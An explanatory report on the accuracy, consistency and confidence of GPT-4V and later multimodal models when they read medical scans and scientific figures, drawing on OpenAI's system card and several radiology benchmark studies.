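# How reliably GPT-4V and later AI models read medical and scientific images

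## What OpenAI reported about GPT-4V in September 2023

A multimodal model is an AI model that can take images as well as text and answers in text. People use such models to describe photographs, read charts and documents, and explain what an X-ray or scientific figure shows. GPT-4V, which OpenAI released in September 2023, was one of the first in wide use. It is GPT-4, the company's main language model at the time, with image input. OpenAI finished training it in 2022 and gave the first outside users access in March 2023.

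OpenAI published the first account of how well GPT-4V read medical and scientific images in its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card*, dated September 25, 2023. A system card is a developer's report on a model's tested risks, limits and safeguards. For medicine and science, this one relies on red teaming, in which outside experts search a model for failures before release. OpenAI had reason to look at medicine because early testers were asking the model for diagnoses, treatment recommendations and advice on taking medication. The company found these requests in a sample of prompts from July and August 2023, drawn from more than a thousand testers who had used the model over three months.

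### The picture a model receives

An ordinary X-ray is one flat image in which everything between the X-ray source and the detector overlaps. Computed tomography (CT) takes X-ray measurements from many angles, and a computer combines them into cross-sections, or slices, of the body. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) produces similar slices with magnetic fields and radio waves. A CT or MRI study is a stack of these slices, often hundreds. A radiologist scrolls through the stack, follows a suspicious spot from one slice to the next and adjusts the contrast to bring out bone, lung or soft tissue.

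Someone who asks a chatbot about a scan usually uploads one exported picture, without the neighbouring slices. The picture also loses most of the contrast range, because a CT scanner records far more shades of grey than a screen picture holds, and whoever exports the slice has already chosen which tissues will show up clearly. The hospital's own file records how the patient lay in the scanner, but the model does not receive that information either. According to OpenAI's current developer documentation, the model accepts ordinary picture formats such as PNG and JPEG and does not process metadata. The documentation also allows up to 1,500 images in one request, so a developer could now submit a whole stack as separate pictures, but a patient with only a screenshot could not.

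Orientation matters because radiologists view a scan as if the patient were facing them, so the patient's left is on the right of the image. Under this radiological convention, a collapsed left lung appears on the right-hand side of a chest X-ray, and a reader who does not know the convention, or forgets it, will report a collapsed right lung. Doctors may treat a collapsed lung by putting a tube into the chest to let out trapped air. A tube on the wrong side punctures the healthy half of the chest and leaves the collapsed lung untreated. The convention also holds for CT and MRI cross-sections, which the viewer sees as if looking from the patient's feet toward the head.

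### What the testers found

OpenAI asked medically trained testers to probe the model's medical advice, especially when it was given medical images. They tested it from the points of view of a layperson looking for advice and a professional with medical education.

The first problem is inconsistency. The model "would occasionally give accurate responses" and could sometimes give wrong ones to the same question. OpenAI does not specify whether the testers resubmitted the same image with the same wording, or how many times they tried. Chatbots normally generate text with some randomness, so different answers to an identical prompt suggest that randomness is the cause. If the testers reworded the question, the change suggests sensitivity to phrasing. Either would concern a doctor, but the two causes need different remedies.

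The second finding is that GPT-4V can misread direction in medical images. OpenAI gives examples of what it calls unreliable performance for medical purposes, and attributes the danger to an "incorrect or decontextualized interpretation of the directionality of medical imaging". It explains the left-right convention for these images and adds that misdiagnosing laterality, meaning which side of the patient's body a finding is on, is very dangerous for any number of conditions. The card gives only examples of this problem, which later researchers tested systematically.

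Testers also got mixed results with scientific images. GPT-4V could read complex, specialised images from publications, and it sometimes assessed claims from recent papers critically and well. But it also misread labels, symbols, positions and colours in figures, and could state factual errors in an authoritative tone. It misidentified fentanyl, carfentanil and cocaine from drawings of their chemical structures. OpenAI concluded that nobody should use the model for high-risk tasks such as identifying dangerous compounds or foods.

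OpenAI did not consider the then-current version of GPT-4V "fit for performing any medical function", or a substitute for professional advice, diagnosis, treatment or judgment.

### Whether the findings support the verdict

OpenAI justified the verdict in half a sentence, by pointing to imperfect performance and to the risks that come with inaccuracies. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly like this:

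1. GPT-4V makes errors when it interprets medical images.
2. Nobody can tell beforehand which of its answers will be wrong.
3. Some of the errors, such as a diagnosis on the wrong side of the body, can seriously harm a patient.
4. A tool that makes dangerous errors unpredictably should not perform a medical function.
5. So GPT-4V should not perform one.

The examples establish the first premise, and one clear example would have been enough.

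The claim that GPT-4V's errors are unpredictable has decent support. If the model is right on one attempt and wrong on the next, a user who asks once cannot know which answer they got, and the model's tone may not help them tell. Blind and low-vision people who tried GPT-4V through the app Be My Eyes complained of basic errors delivered with "misleading matter-of-fact confidence", including one about a menu item that did not exist. But "unpredictable" is a stronger word than "inconsistent", and the directional errors could have been predictable. If the model always took the right of the picture for the patient's right, a user could correct the mistake by swapping the sides. The danger is greatest when a model follows the convention that the right of the picture shows the patient's left only some of the time, and OpenAI does not report which of these patterns the testers saw.

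Premise three doesn't require statistics, but the amount of harm depends on who is reading. A radiologist with the scan on the screen has a good chance of noticing a swapped side, while a patient at home has almost no chance.

The argument is weakest at its fourth premise. Radiologists also make errors, some of them dangerous, and they cannot say in advance which of their reports will be wrong. If unpredictable, dangerous errors were enough to disqualify a reader of scans, they would disqualify every human reader. Whether a reader is acceptable depends on how often the errors happen, how bad they are, and how the alternatives compare. The card contains no error rate for medical images, no number of cases and no comparison with doctors.

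None of the quantitative tests in OpenAI's system card used medical images. OpenAI tested whether the model could choose the right answer out of five, and scored it on recognising gender, race and age, identifying people, and solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. It also compared early and launch versions of the model on stereotyping and on attempts to get around its safeguards, but published no such comparison for scans. OpenAI thanks 25 testers by name in the card but does not say which of them had medical training.

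Even a longer account of the red teaming would not have shown how often GPT-4V fails, because testers look where they expect trouble. If they find ten failures in twenty attempts, the true failure rate on a hospital's ordinary scans could be far below one half, and if they find none, they may have looked in the wrong places. But they can establish that a kind of failure exists, so that others know what to measure. For example, a general accuracy test might have counted the swapped sides as a few more wrong answers, but testers who knew the convention recognised a distinct problem.

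A good defense of OpenAI is that it claimed only that GPT-4V was unfit, not that it was worse than a doctor, and a lack of evidence that the tool is reliable is enough to justify that claim. In medicine, whoever wants to use a tool normally has to prove that it is reliable, and the standard of proof is high. For example, to be 95% confident that a model names the wrong side in fewer than 1% of scans, a hospital would need to test it on about 300 typical scans, chosen without regard to difficulty, and the model would have to get the side right on every one. The card reports no test close to this. On this reading, the fourth premise becomes "nobody should give a medical function to a tool whose errors can be dangerous and whose reliability nobody has shown", and the argument succeeds.

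The repaired argument supports a conclusion only about September 2023 and the evidence then available. It leaves open how far short the model fell, so the card can't be cited as proof that GPT-4V was usually wrong about scans. The argument also treats not using the model as the safe default, which is plausible where a radiologist is available but less so where the alternative is no reading at all. And "any medical function" includes simple tasks, such as recognising that a picture is a chest X-ray, on which the card has no evidence either way. Still, the caution seems right for a company releasing a product to the general public, and OpenAI limited its verdict to "the current version".

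### A warning without a block

OpenAI judged GPT-4V unfit for medical use, but the refusals it describes in the card do not include questions about scans. It trained the model to refuse requests to identify a person in a photograph, infer sensitive traits such as age or race, help with illicit behaviour, or draw "ungrounded inferences" (conclusions that the supplied image and text do not justify, such as what job a woman in a photograph has). OpenAI reports that in its internal tests the model refused more than 98% of requests to identify people, 97.2% of requests for illicit advice and all requests for ungrounded inferences.

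Requests to interpret an X-ray or a CT slice are not on the list. They also don't count as requests for ungrounded inference, because a scan often contains the answer. So OpenAI gave users its verdict on medical use as a written warning, and the card describes no mechanism to enforce it.

### OpenAI's statements since then

OpenAI still publishes this warning for newer models. Its older developer guide to GPT-4 with vision described the model as "not suitable for interpreting specialized medical images like CT scans" and advised against using it for medical advice. By May 2024 the same words were in the ChatGPT help pages, from which a blogger copied them into *Size and model limitations for image* (2024). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Image Inputs FAQ*, last updated around late October 2026, still contains them. So does the current developer documentation, which is undated but covers GPT-6 Astra, a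 model several generations after GPT-4V.

OpenAI's wording is weak evidence that the company has concluded its 2026 models still cannot read a CT scan. The wording has stayed the same while the models have changed many times, so it probably reflects a standing policy more than a fresh test. OpenAI also gives no measurements to support it.

OpenAI's strictest language applies to the customers with the most medical training, the hospitals and other health organisations that use ChatGPT for Healthcare. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, forbid them to use the product to analyze medical images or signals such as ECG waveforms. Under a separate clause, all of OpenAI's services are "not intended for use in the diagnosis or treatment of any health ...". The ban on images was already in force on July 9, 2026, according to *ChatGPT for Healthcare Use Restrictions*, a record by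 ConductAtlas, an independent service that monitors companies' terms. ConductAtlas suggests that OpenAI may be trying to keep the product from being classed as a medical device under US rules, which can cover software that analyzes medical images. If so, the ban is weak evidence of how well the models perform. OpenAI expanded the product three days after the November update, and its *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* advertises agents that operate healthcare software, better clinical answers and new plugins.

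OpenAI's general rules of use are looser. Its *Usage policies* (2026), effective November 20, contain no rule about reading scans. They prohibit building or offering AI tools that give others tailored advice requiring a license, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. They also prohibit automating high-stakes medical actions without human review. A patient who uploads their own X-ray out of curiosity is doing neither. An earlier version, dated October 29, 2025, had a similar rule about licensed advice, which led to reports that ChatGPT would stop discussing health. OpenAI denied this, telling CTV News that the terms had not changed and that ChatGPT had never been a substitute for professional advice (*OpenAI updates policies so ChatGPT won't provide medical or legal advice*).

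OpenAI now also markets health features to patients. On January 7, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) announced a service that draws on users' medical records and wellness apps, which it described as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Yet Information Age's *Would you trust ChatGPT with your medical data* noted that the marketing material showed users asking how to examine scans and lab results. By the wider launch on July 23, more than 300 million people a week were bringing health questions to ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). The company cautioned that the system can make mistakes and does not replace medical professionals. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT* repeated that the feature is not for diagnosis or treatment, but did not mention scans. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Clinicians*, a mid-2026 help page for a free version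 aimed at individual US clinicians, lists "reasoning through differentials" (weighing the possible diagnoses) among the common uses, but does not list scans.

All of these cautions are in documents that users have to find for themselves, and the models may not repeat them when someone uploads a scan. AuntMinnie's *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams* covers a study of this in *npj Digital Medicine*. The researchers tested 18 commercial models, six of them from OpenAI, with patients' questions and with images that included 500 mammograms. They wrote that emerging evidence suggests the models don't consistently attach a medical disclaimer, though many people assume they do.

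## Errors of position in scans and scientific figures

The location of an organ on a scan can mean its place in the picture, its side of the patient's body, or where it lies in most people. On a normal CT slice of the abdomen, the liver is on the left of the picture but on the patient's right, because of the radiological convention. The liver lies on the right in almost everyone, so a model can identify its usual side without using the picture. Knowledge of where organs usually lie is called an anatomical prior.

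Most patients have their liver on the right, so a model that always places it there will almost always be correct, even if it ignores the scan. This makes it hard to tell from ordinary scans whether a model is reading the image or relying on knowledge of typical anatomy. That knowledge doesn't help with the side of a collapsed lung or a kidney stone, which can occur on either side. The model has to find the abnormality in the image and then apply the convention for left and right.

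### Patients with mirrored organs

In people with situs inversus, all the organs are mirrored, so the heart points to the right and the liver lies on the left. About 1 in 10,000 people have it, according to *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025). Their scans are an imperfect test of whether a model relies on the image or on its prior about normal anatomy, because a correctly displayed slice from one of these patients looks just like a flipped slice from an ordinary patient. Even an expert in anatomy couldn't tell the two apart.

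Doctors use information from outside the anatomy to tell left from right in a scan. On a chest X-ray, they check that the side marker is not misplaced and then look at the heart and the stomach bubble, as *Imaging findings in a case of situs inversus totalis* describes. For CT and MRI, viewing software uses the metadata in the hospital's file to display left and right correctly. Flips are very unlikely with these files and usually come from human error, according to *A Neural Network Approach to Identify Left–Right Orientation of Anatomical Brain MRI*. But the metadata can be wrong, especially after researchers convert files, and *Beware (Surprisingly Common) Left-Right Flips in Your MRI Data* warns that flips are hard to see in the brain because its two halves look so similar. Without the metadata, a chatbot has to guess which side is left unless the picture includes a side marker.

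When a scan shows mirrored organs, the best guess may well be that the patient's anatomy is normal and the image was flipped. If people accidentally flip one uploaded scan in 1,000, a million uploads would include about 1,000 flipped scans of patients with normal anatomy and 100 correct scans of patients with situs inversus. A scan showing mirrored organs would then be ten times as likely to be flipped as to be correct.

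Mayer and colleagues compared 25 models on 100 images of rare anatomy and 100 matching images of typical anatomy. One question was which side of the patient's body the tip of the heart is on. For patients with situs inversus, most models wrongly answered left. But the test has only four such images, and the researchers removed markings that could give away an answer. If they also removed the side markers, "left" was a reasonable answer.

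Their counting questions don't have this problem, because flipping a hand doesn't change the number of fingers. The models answered "five" in 74% of cases when shown hands with extra fingers, and "two" in 96% when shown a single fused kidney. Over the whole test, GPT-5 scored 79.9% on typical anatomy and 43.9% on rare anatomy, while three medical students with little radiology experience scored 91.2% and 83.0%. About seven in eight of GPT-5's errors on rare anatomy were answers that would have been right for a typical body.

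Warning the models that the anatomy might be unusual raised most models' scores by 4 to 14 percentage points but did not close the gap. Extra reasoning time made little difference. Errors also occurred when a model drew its answer instead of writing it. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to draw a box around every finger, kidney or other structure, it drew the right number of boxes on 83.7% of the typical images and 9.9% of the rare ones.

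### GPT-4o on rotated and flipped CT slices

In *Your other Left!*, Wolf, Hillenhagen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models read positions from the scan or relied on expectations about normal anatomy, without needing patients with rare anatomy. For their test, Medical Imaging Relative Positioning (MIRP), they took 4,878 slices from public collections of abdominal CT scans and randomly rotated and flipped them. Software that automatically outlines organs supplied the correct positions. For each slice, the researchers asked a yes/no question about two structures, such as "Is the left kidney below the stomach?" The correct answer was yes for half the questions, so guessing would score 50%.

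GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4V, and three models that anyone can download (Pixtral, Llama 3.2 and Janus Pro) all scored around 50% over three runs.

GPT-4o's answers to the left/right questions agreed with the picture 50.6% of the time and with normal anatomy 75.7% of the time. Because the images were turned at random, a model that read them would have scored high against the picture and about 50% against anatomy. GPT-4o also beat chance only on the arrangements where the picture's left and right matched the patient's, as it would if it were answering from memory.

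The prompt told the models to base their answers on the image rather than on anatomy, which makes it less likely that GPT-4o understood the scans but used "right" in the medical sense, to mean the patient's right. A further experiment also counts against this explanation. The researchers put a letter on each of the two organs. When the questions named the organs, as in "Is the left kidney (A) below the stomach (B)?", GPT-4o scored about 60%. When they used only the letters, as in "Is the letter A below the letter B?", it scored more than 85%. The letters were there both times, so GPT-4o could see where things were, and the organ names caused mistakes.

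Confusion between the picture's right and the patient's right can explain only part of GPT-4o's failure. Although removing the names also removes any reason to think of the patient's right, GPT-4o was near chance on the whole set of unmarked slices, which included questions about above and below, where this confusion cannot arise. The prior is the better explanation for GPT-4o, but it does not explain every model's errors. Llama 3.2 and Janus Pro had trouble even with markers on a blank white background.

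Relying on typical anatomy usually gives GPT-4o the correct side for an organ on a normal scan. It fails when surgery, a tumour or unusual anatomy has moved an organ, which is when a doctor most needs to know its position.

### Side errors in later tests

Some left-right errors have a simpler cause, the model's failure to apply the radiological convention. *MedGround* (2026) used a multimodal model to check statements about chest X-rays and found that the model rejected valid statements that mentioned left or right. Reminding the model of the convention raised the overall pass rate from 88.95% to 97.22%, so at least some of the errors were systematic. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the pass rate would also rise if the reminder only made the model more lenient.

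An expert review of medical models in *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), a study of a training method, also found left-right errors. In the reviewers' example, a model places a left-lung lesion in the right lung. They class this as a basic visual error, which a model should avoid before it attempts detailed reasoning.

Newer general-purpose models still do poorly on broader questions about position and size. In *Beyond Medical Diagnostics*, Trinh, Ding and colleagues (2026) built a large set of multiple-choice questions about CT scans. They discarded any question that at least two of three language models answered correctly without the scan, which removed much of the help that prior knowledge can give. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, averaged 39.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 43.1%, compared with 25% for guessing.

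Those averages are a slightly unfair measure of the models, because models that accept only 2D images received three slices through the organ in question, too few for anyone to measure its volume well. Questions about direction are a fairer test. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 51.8% on them, while LLaVA-Med, a small medical model from 2024, scored 73.8%, so the low scores of the general-purpose models were not inevitable.

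Neither of these tests separately measures how often a model names the wrong side of the patient, the error that worried OpenAI's testers. *SPARC-Rad* (Tripathi, Seker and colleagues, 2026) makes laterality (left versus right) a separate category in a test of 300 questions on X-rays, CT and MRI, but it doesn't report any model's score. All the images come from healthy people, so a model could answer some of the questions from what it knows about normal anatomy, without reading the image.

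### How models represent direction

A multimodal model cuts a picture into small patches and labels each with a position code for its row and column. In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use this code to tell left from right. They mirrored only the horizontal part of the code, without changing any pixels, so a patch on the far left carried the code for the far right. If models rely on the code, they should then answer as if the picture had been flipped left to right.

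In the three models that the researchers rely on most, the answer matched the one for the flipped picture on 84.3% to 93.2% of left/right questions. Removing the horizontal code from the models in their main runs lowered left/right accuracy to about 50% but changed up/down accuracy by at most 5.6 points. The language part of a model has its own position information, but mirroring the horizontal component of that information changed at most 2.8% of the left/right answers that the researchers checked.

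Some of the effect comes from disruption alone, because shifting the code by half the picture's width also changed most answers. The models were small, and the pictures were everyday photographs. Still, the experiment shows that a model can get information about left and right from a part of its machinery that has nothing to do with the names of objects. That fits GPT-4o's behaviour with the lettered slices, where it did well until the task involved names. It is unknown whether large commercial models handle scans in the same way.

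*Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (Wasif, Sandhu and Hu, 2026) tested how well models read direction in images that contain no anatomy. It used the eye charts that opticians show to people who can't read, which have rows of the letter E, each pointing left, right, up or down. Four consumer chatbots read the charts in a fast mode and a slower reasoning mode, producing 50,420 judgements of single letters.

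Accuracy ranged from 43.0% for Gemini in fast mode to 97.0% for GPT in fast mode. With reasoning, Grok's accuracy rose from 64.1% to 96.6%, but GPT's fell slightly to 93.3%. Each model's errors clustered on one direction, which differed between models. Most of Claude's wrong answers in fast mode were "down". It misread every letter on the chart where all the Es pointed up and none on the chart where they all pointed down.

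A user would find it hard to correct for such errors, because the preferred direction changed with the product, the mode and the way people accessed the model. With the same detailed prompt, Claude scored 98.6% through the developer interface and 71.7% in the fast mode of the chat app, and nearly all of the difference came from the chart with the Es pointing up. Wasif and colleagues did not log the exact model version at every session, so different versions may account for some of the gaps.

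### Checking whether two scans line up

The strongest evidence of progress comes from a task that requires judging position precisely but not telling the patient's left from right. Doctors and researchers often combine an MRI scan, which shows the brain's structure, with a PET scan, which shows where a radioactive tracer has collected, and the two have to line up. In *Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning*, published in October, Callaghan, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked models whether the two scans were aligned.

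The researchers started with 52 well-aligned pairs and made a misaligned copy of each by shifting the PET scan by 2.5 to 10 millimetres, rotating it by 3.5 to 10 degrees, or both. This gave 104 cases, on which guessing would score 50%. They showed each case in two formats, with either a half-transparent MRI scan or only the outlines of brain structures from the MRI scan laid over the PET scan. In some runs they first showed the model one aligned and one misaligned example.

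| Model | Outlines, no examples | Outlines, two examples | Overlay, no examples | Overlay, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 57.7% | 63.5% | 67.3% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 52.9% | 59.6% | 54.8% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 50.0% | 54.8% | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 74.0% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 97.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 75.0% | 79.8% | 72.1% | 89.0% |

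GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.2 in every format, although the OpenAI models in between sometimes did worse than GPT-5.2. With just two examples, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.1% on the overlays, making three errors in 104 cases.

Without examples, GPT-6 Astra scored 74.0% on the outlines. It passed every aligned pair but caught only 48.1% of the misaligned ones, and it reliably caught only large misalignments. The overall score therefore overstates its usefulness for quality control, where the purpose is to catch bad pairs. A small model that the researchers trained specifically for the outlines scored above 98%, but it did not transfer well to the overlays.

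GPT-6 Astra could also detect errors that the researchers had not made artificially. They tested it on 30 real failures of alignment software and 10 successful alignments. Without examples, it detected 73% of the failures in the outline format and 80% in the overlays, again with no false alarms.

These results show that the best models of late 2026 can judge small differences in position on medical images, at least when the images are displayed in certain ways. They don't show that GPT-6 Astra can identify the correct side of the patient, because the right answer would still be "aligned" if both scans were mirrored. The task also doesn't ask for a diagnosis.

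### Labels, symbols and chemical structures

In a scientific figure, a label's position shows what it refers to. OpenAI's testers found that GPT-4V sometimes merged two pieces of text that were close together. In one diagram, it could combine "multipotent hematopoietic stem cell (HSC)" and "self-renewing division" into a meaningless term. The first is a type of cell that produces blood, and the second is a process by which such cells copy themselves.

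The testers' other examples, such as missed symbols and confused colours, can reverse a figure's meaning. A model that misses a minus sign reads a loss as a gain, and one that mixes up two colours in a graph may attribute the drug's effect to the placebo.

Small errors matter even more in drawings of chemical structures, because a substance's identity depends on which atoms connect to which. Fentanyl and carfentanil, two of the drugs that GPT-4V misidentified, share most of their structure. A model that recognises the general shape but overlooks one group of atoms could mistake one for the other. OpenAI gives no error rate for these drawings or for scans.

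The order in which a model is shown several pictures can also affect its answer. When testers showed GPT-4V the flags of different states and asked which state to move to, it favoured whichever flag came first. Anyone asking a model to compare two graphs can check for this bias by trying both orders.

The eye-chart study offers some evidence on whether later models still miss symbols. Each clean chart of Es had exactly 61 letters. In 2026, GPT in reasoning mode reported 61 in 96% of trials. Grok did so in only 16% of trials in fast mode and 26% in reasoning mode, and typically reported 66.

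That result doesn't show whether a model can correctly read merged labels, colour keys or chemical structures. A model could read every E correctly and still match a curve to the wrong entry in the key. The alignment scores don't show this either, because comparing two outlines requires no reading. OpenAI's 2023 examples of these errors are a good list of what to check in a newer model's answer, but they are not evidence that the newer model makes the same mistakes.

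## Accuracy, consistency and confidence compared with radiologists

Accuracy is the share of cases in which a model's answer matches the reference diagnosis, which the study treats as correct. Consistency is how often the model gives the same answer when given the same image and question again. A model can have one without the other. For example, a model that answers "pneumonia" to every chest X-ray is perfectly consistent but mostly wrong, and repeating the question won't reveal its errors.

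If a model's confidence reliably marked its doubtful answers, a doctor could save time by checking only those. A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. But a model that is right in 30% of cases and always says it is 30% sure is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. Confidence also has to separate right answers from wrong ones, as *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026), a study of Spain's medical residency exam, points out.

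### Measuring consistency

OpenAI's testers noticed that GPT-4V gave inconsistent answers, but OpenAI published no measurement. The simplest one is the share of cases that get the same result in two runs. This flatters a model that is nearly always wrong, because two bad runs will both be wrong on most cases by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

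A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Suppose a model reads 50 cases twice and gets 15 right each time. Both runs are right on 10 cases and both are wrong on 30, so they agree on 40 of 50, or 0.80. If the runs were unrelated, both would be right on 0.09 of cases (0.3 × 0.3) and both wrong on 0.49 (0.7 × 0.7), so chance agreement is 0.58. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52.

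Both runs have an accuracy of 30%, but the answers for ten patients were right in one run and wrong in the other. Comparing accuracy alone would miss these changes.

### GPT-4V on hospital images

Doctors began testing GPT-4V within weeks of its release. In *GPT-4V(ision) Unsuitable for Clinical Care and Education* (2023), physicians and senior residents graded the model's answers on CT and MRI scans, ECGs and clinical photographs. They found that it could identify and explain medical images but was poor at diagnosis and clinical decisions.

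Brin, Sorin and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing GPT-4 multimodal performance in radiological image analysis*, tested GPT-4V on 230 images from one week in an Israeli emergency room. They chose clear-cut cases that a first-year radiology resident can typically diagnose. GPT-4V always recognised the type of scan and named the right part of the body 87.1% of the time, but it got the finding right only 35.2% of the time. Its accuracy on findings was 66.7% for X-rays, 36.4% for CT and 9.1% for ultrasound.

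The 35.2% includes normal images, which made up 105 of the 216 images for which GPT-4V gave an answer about disease. A program that answered "normal" every time would therefore have scored 48.6%. GPT-4V scored lower because it reported disease in 58.1% of the normal images.

Two years of development brought limited improvement. In January 2026 Brin's group published results for GPT-5 on the same 230 images, which AuntMinnieEurope's *Doubts cast on clinical readiness of ChatGPT-5* summarises. GPT-5 named the right body region in 97.8% of cases and the right finding in 40%, still below the 48.3% that always answering "normal" would score. Accuracy rose greatly on ultrasound, to 33.8%, but fell to 30.1% on CT. The share of images in which the model invented at least one finding rose from 46.8% to 60%.

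In *Revolution or risk?*, Huppertz, Siepmann and colleagues (2024) also measured GPT-4V's consistency and confidence, using 206 images from a German university hospital. When they asked it to rate its certainty from 0 to 10, its ratings ranged from 4 to 8 and had no significant relation to accuracy. Even when it gave a rating of 8, it was right less than half the time.

They also resubmitted 20 of the images. GPT-4V's diagnosis apparently matched its first one in 19 cases after 30 days and in 14 after 90 days. OpenAI may have updated the model in between, so the changes may not be purely random. A hospital would have to keep retesting the product whatever the cause.

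### Radiology's Last Exam

The best-known comparison with radiologists, *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025), uses much harder cases. Two experienced radiologists selected 50 X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans, each with a single clear diagnosis. Four board-certified radiologists, four trainees and five AI models had to name the most specific diagnosis from the image, without any patient history. An exact answer earned one point, and a partly correct answer earned half a point. The researchers ran each model three times through its consumer website in August 2025.

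| Reader | Accuracy | Mean kappa between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 83% | not measured |
| Trainees | 45% | not measured |
| GPT-5 | 30% | 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 0.53 |
| OpenAI o3 | 23% | 0.61 |
| Grok-4 | 12% | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% | −0.01 |

More reasoning barely improved GPT-5's score. Through the API, it scored 25% at low reasoning effort and 26% at high effort, which took six times as long.

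Datta and colleagues call GPT-5's consistency "substantial", but they calculated kappa from its scores, not its diagnoses. If GPT-5 wrongly diagnosed a tumour in one run and an infection in the next, both answers scored zero and counted as agreement. If every answer were simply right or wrong, a kappa of 0.64 at 30% accuracy would mean that the scores for seven or eight of the 50 cases changed between two runs. Since most of its answers were wrong, its diagnoses may have varied much more than the kappa suggests.

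Claude Opus 4.1's kappa is misleading in the other direction. Suppose two runs each get one case right out of 50, but a different case each time. The runs agree on 48 cases, or 96%, but chance agreement is 96.08%, so kappa is −0.02, which is within the range the researchers found for Claude. At 1% accuracy, kappa depends on one or two lucky answers, so it barely measures whether the model repeats itself.

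The researchers also read the models' written reasoning and sorted the errors into types. In perceptual errors, a model misses a finding, reports one that isn't there or puts it in the wrong place. In one case the ureter, the tube from the kidney, bulged into the bladder. GPT-5 missed the bulge, reported cysts in two normal kidneys and diagnosed polycystic kidney disease. In interpretive errors, the model identifies the finding but draws the wrong conclusion. GPT-5 identified a raised collarbone, a sign that it had separated from the shoulder blade, but diagnosed a dislocated shoulder. In communication errors, the conclusion contradicts the model's own description. Other errors involve tendencies such as sticking to a first guess.

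This is a useful checklist for anyone reviewing a model's answer, but the researchers give examples of each type without counting how often it occurs. A model's written reasoning is also not a reliable record of how it reached its answer. The diagnosis could already have been the most likely answer before the model generated the sentence about cysts, which would then only justify it.

### Whether Gemini 3 Pro beat the trainees

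In November 2025 the same researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro on the 50 cases and announced the result in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025). The model scored 51% through the web interface and averaged 57% over three runs through the developer interface, compared with 45% for the trainees.

The improvement over GPT-5's 30% is large, but the claim about trainees depends on a doubtful average of 45%. The original paper also reports that the trainees scored 57% on the 24 CT cases, 58% on the 13 MRI cases and 53% on the 13 X-rays. Weighted by the number of cases, these figures average about 56%. The radiologists' figures by type of scan also average about 87% instead of the reported 83%, while all five models' figures match their totals, so the mistake seems to be in the human scores. If 56% is correct, Gemini 3 Pro did worse than the trainees in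 the web test and about the same in the others. Even a correct average would be imprecise, because there were only four trainees and 50 cases.

The announcement also calls Gemini 3 Pro's performance stable because its three runs scored 29.5, 26 and 30 points out of 50. But runs with similar totals can differ on many individual answers, as the worked example shows.

*Item-Level Evaluation of Multimodal Large Language Models in Neuroradiology* (2026) compared models with expert neuroradiologists on 106 multiple-choice questions about images of the brain and nervous system. The experts averaged 91.5%. GPT-5 scored 23.6 percentage points lower and Gemini 2.5 scored 21.7 points lower. Both were more accurate than earlier versions, but the gains did not always come with better consistency between runs.

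### Knowing when not to answer

The first RadLE prompted the models to give only a diagnosis, with no statement of uncertainty. A test like this rewards guessing, since a wrong answer scores no worse than a blank one. In medicine, a wrong answer can do much more harm than no answer, because a patient who might ask a doctor after hearing "I don't know" may not do so after a confident wrong diagnosis.

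RadLE 2.0, which the group released in mid-2026, therefore lets models decline to answer. Under the rules described in The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the model gives a diagnosis for each of 200 cases and rates its confidence from 0 to 4, or says "I don't know". A correct answer with high confidence earns full points, a wrong one with high confidence loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero.

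The maximum is 2,000 points, or 10 per case. Under these rules, a model that gives every answer with full confidence scores 400 if it gets 120 cases right and 80 wrong. It scores 800 if it gets 100 right and 20 wrong and abstains on 80, despite making fewer correct diagnoses.

The radiologists scored 988.7, while the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. The gap in raw accuracy was much smaller, and Gemini 3 Pro came close to the radiologists. According to the researchers, several models would have scored much better if they had abstained more often. The problem was worst among open-weight models and models built for medicine, which tried to answer nearly every case and were often confidently wrong.

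By mid-2026 the best models had nearly caught up with radiologists at diagnosing difficult cases from a single image, but not at judging when their answer was good enough to give. These results predate GPT-6 Astra and the other leading models of late 2026, and the gap may have narrowed since.

The score only partly measures calibration. If the lower confidence levels reduce the gain and the loss equally, an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns the most points, on average, when the model reports full confidence. The score rewards a model for answering when it is more likely right than wrong, but not for reporting exactly how likely it is to be right.

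*Confident but Unreliable* (2026), which tested six models on brain MRI, also found that a model could do well on one of accuracy, confidence and abstention but badly on another. Gemma-4-12B did best on the multiple-choice questions, but it was among the most overconfident when it was wrong and was one of the two models that most often invented findings. When shown images that were not of brains, it declined to answer 75% of the time, the highest rate of the six models. The lowest was 36.8%.

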